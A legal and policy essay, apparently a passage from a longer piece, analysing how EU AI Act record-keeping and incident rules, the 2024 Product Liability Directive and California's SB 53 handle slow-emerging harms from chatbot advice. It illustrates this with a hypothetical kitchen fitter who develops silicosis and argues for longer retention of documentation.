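Articles 72 and 73 may have little effect for now. They apply to high-risk systems, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The Omnibus also exempts systems released before those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, these provisions mean the two articles could cover no system today, though a court might read them differently. The exemption extends to new copies of an old design, so a company could go on selling the same system for years without keeping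 the required logs.

### What the records would show

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Under Article 19, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, *providers* must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations that use the system.

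Six months of logs would be enough for a harm that surfaces as quickly as the bromide poisoning did. But if flaws in AI-written code last as long as those in human-written code, developers will fix only about 11 percent of them within that time.

*Article 18*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system's release. If a system stayed in service for 40 months, as GPT-4 did, its provider could discard the documentation six years and eight months after the last answer. The documentation can show how the company designed and tested the system, but it doesn't include the model's weights, so nobody could use it to run a replay test.

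Monitoring could in principle reveal slow damage while a system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect data "actively and systematically" from deployers or other sources. However, the aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and a company could do that without asking what happened to the people affected. The duty covers the system's "lifetime", which presumably ends when the provider retires it. Much will depend on the Commission's guidance, due by 2 September 2027, which will include a template for monitoring plans that the Omnibus made voluntary.

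### Incident deadlines start when somebody notices

The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. All three periods start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered.

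The definition of a serious incident includes some late harms because it covers damage that a system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that a company would have to report harm even if the harm came only after a doctor acted on the system's output. For medical devices, though, the Act requires companies to report only violations of fundamental rights, and physical injuries fall under the separate rules for devices.

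Article 73 also protects some evidence. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is useful if the system is still running, but if the provider retired it five years earlier, there may be no evidence left to protect.

Chatbot developers have a separate duty to report serious incidents if their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the requirement in Article 55 and notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions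 of GPT-4o by then.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, depending on the type of harm. They also agree to keep incident records for at least five years and documentation on each model for ten. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Ezell and colleagues noted that companies were to analyse the root cause of an incident under a draft of the code, but that the EU had not described how to do this or what information to use.

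California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, also starts its reporting deadlines at discovery. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a model, so developers wouldn't have to report an ordinary case of bad medical advice. It also doesn't give injured people a new right to sue.

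### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* includes software in its definition of a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points out that a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

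The new law covers products released after 8 December 2026, and older products remain under a 1985 directive. The original text said 9 December, which left products released that day under neither law, and the EU corrected it in May.

Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Someone who suffered psychosis could therefore claim, but a borrower turned down by a faulty credit model could not.

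The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. In some situations the court will presume part of this, unless the company proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
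| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

To obtain evidence, the victim must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose what is "at the defendant's disposal". A log that the company lawfully deleted years ago is not at its disposal, so failing to produce it probably doesn't trigger the first presumption. The rule therefore gives companies another reason to delete logs.

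Replay tests on newer models have limited value in court, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for slow harms that nobody has studied yet, although member states may remove it.

For chatbots, the biggest uncertainty may be whether bad advice makes software defective. The recital that covers AI developers also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that the same applies to a chatbot's answer. The victim could reply that a newspaper only carries its author's words, whereas the chatbot produced the advice itself, so the fault lies in how the software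 works. The victim's argument seems stronger, but a court could reject it.

The directive handles unknown manufacturers differently from California's market-share rule. If the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. When several companies are liable for the same damage, any of them can be required to pay for all of it. But the victim still has to know which product gave the advice.

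### An answer in 2027 and a diagnosis in 2034

A victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The final limit is ten years from the product's release, whatever the victim knew, but it rises to 25 if a personal injury developed too slowly for the victim to sue within ten. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes these as cases where medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge.

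In a hypothetical case, a kitchen fitter asks a chatbot whether he needs a mask to cut quartz worktops, and it answers that an open window is enough. He follows this advice for years, and the dust scars his lungs. The developer keeps its logs for six months, the minimum that the AI Act will set for high-risk systems, although that minimum doesn't apply to this chatbot.

| Date | Event | Evidence that remains | Effect on a claim |
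|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer releases the model | All of it | The ten-year limit starts |
| 18 January 2027 | The chatbot gives the advice | All of it, including the conversation | He has no injury to claim for |
| 18 July 2027 | The developer deletes the log | The working model and its documentation | He can no longer prove the exact words |
| 1 March 2028 | The developer retires the model | The documentation, and the weights if the developer keeps them | He can no longer test the model himself |
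| 3 April 2034 | A doctor diagnoses silicosis, and he remembers the advice | The same, plus his memory and medical records | The three-year period starts |
| 11 January 2037 | Ten years have passed since the release | The developer may discard the documentation | His claim expires |

The fitter bears the burden of proof whenever he sues. If he could have sued in the spring of 2027, the court could have ordered the developer to produce the conversation, and would have presumed a defect if the developer refused. In 2034, he has to make his claim plausible without the conversation.

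If the weights survive, he could ask the court for a replay test, although the directive doesn't specify whether disclosing evidence includes running a model. If the test shows that this version often gave the same advice and the court finds the version defective, the court should presume that the defect caused his silicosis, because the disease is a typical result of breathing stone dust. The developer could still argue that the worker would have gone without a mask even without the advice.

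If the weights are gone, the claimant has to rely on the last presumption in the earlier table. He certainly faces excessive difficulties in proving his case, but he still has to show that a defect was likely, and his own memory may not be enough. The developer could also ask for its liability to be reduced if the claimant ignored a warning on the packaging.

The diagnosis comes 2,632 days after the advice. If the developer learns of it that day and reports it within 15 days, the authorities will hear of it within 2,647 days of the advice. A two-day deadline would shorten that time by half a percent.

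Regulators may also be too late. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems such as ChatGPT, where one company built both the model and the product. The Office can order the company to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance, but it can't recover logs that have already been deleted. Its power to impose fines expires five years after an infringement ends. If the developer broke the AI Act only while the model was running, that power would expire in March 2033, a year before the diagnosis.

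The 25-year limit doesn't help the fitter, because he learns of his illness while he still has time to sue. His three years to sue would have lasted until April 2037, but the ten-year limit ends them almost 12 weeks early. If the disease had not appeared until 2038, he could have sued until 2041.

The extension covers an injury's latency but may not cover the time it then takes to discover the cause. If he fell ill in 2030 but nobody connected the illness with the chatbot until 2038, the developer could argue that the extension didn't apply because the illness itself had not been slow to develop. Property damage gets no extension, so the homeowner with the rotting floor would have at most ten years to sue.

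### What an update does to the ten-year limit

A *substantial modification* starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Where product safety rules don't define the term, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the nature of the risk. A small correction wouldn't qualify. A developer might avoid restarting the period by describing future updates broadly enough in that first assessment.

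It isn't obvious how this applies to a chatbot that keeps its name for years while the models behind it change. Suppose the fitter's chatbot first launched in November 2022:

| How a court might treat it | When the ten years end |
|---|---|
| Each new model is a new product | January 2037 |
| The chatbot is one product, and the January 2027 model was not a substantial modification | November 2032 |
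| He asked again in October 2027, after a substantial modification that September | September 2037 |

In the second row, his claim would expire more than a year before the diagnosis, because the 1985 directive would apply and it has no 25-year extension. Lawyers also disagreed about whether that directive covered software. In the third row, he has the full three years, until April 2037, which is almost 12 weeks longer than he would otherwise have, but only if he can show that the modified version gave him the advice. A record of the model version could therefore determine whether he is in time to sue, as well as whom he should blame.

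### Should companies keep records for longer?

The strongest argument for longer record-keeping duties is the mismatch between the laws' own deadlines. The 25-year extension is only for people who could not sue within ten years of a product's release, but the AI Act's duty to keep technical documentation ends ten years after release. Everyone who needs the extension will therefore sue after the company was free to discard documents they would need as evidence. If the model was in service for only a few months, they will also sue at least nine years after the company was allowed to delete the logs.

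Companies can't be relied on to keep records voluntarily. They don't know in advance whether their logs will help or harm them in court, and deleting everything is cheaper.

European lawmakers have recently been more worried about the cost of the rules. The Omnibus describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected", partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. This is a reasonable argument for postponing the rules, but it doesn't show that six months is the right retention period once they start. Longer retention would be hardest for small companies. It would also raise the same privacy objections as keeping chat logs, because the logs of high-risk systems may contain details about patients, borrowers and job applicants. Even with a longer period, a harm that nobody is looking for would still go unnoticed.

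These objections are much weaker for technical documentation, which need not contain users' data. Extending the duty to keep documentation to 25 years for systems that could cause slow injuries would cost little and would match the liability rule. Keeping full logs that long is harder to justify, but regulators may be able to lengthen the period without a new law. Article 19 already requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and six months is only the minimum. The Commission could advise that six months is too short for software that looks for early signs of cancer, because a missed growth may take years to make the patient ill.
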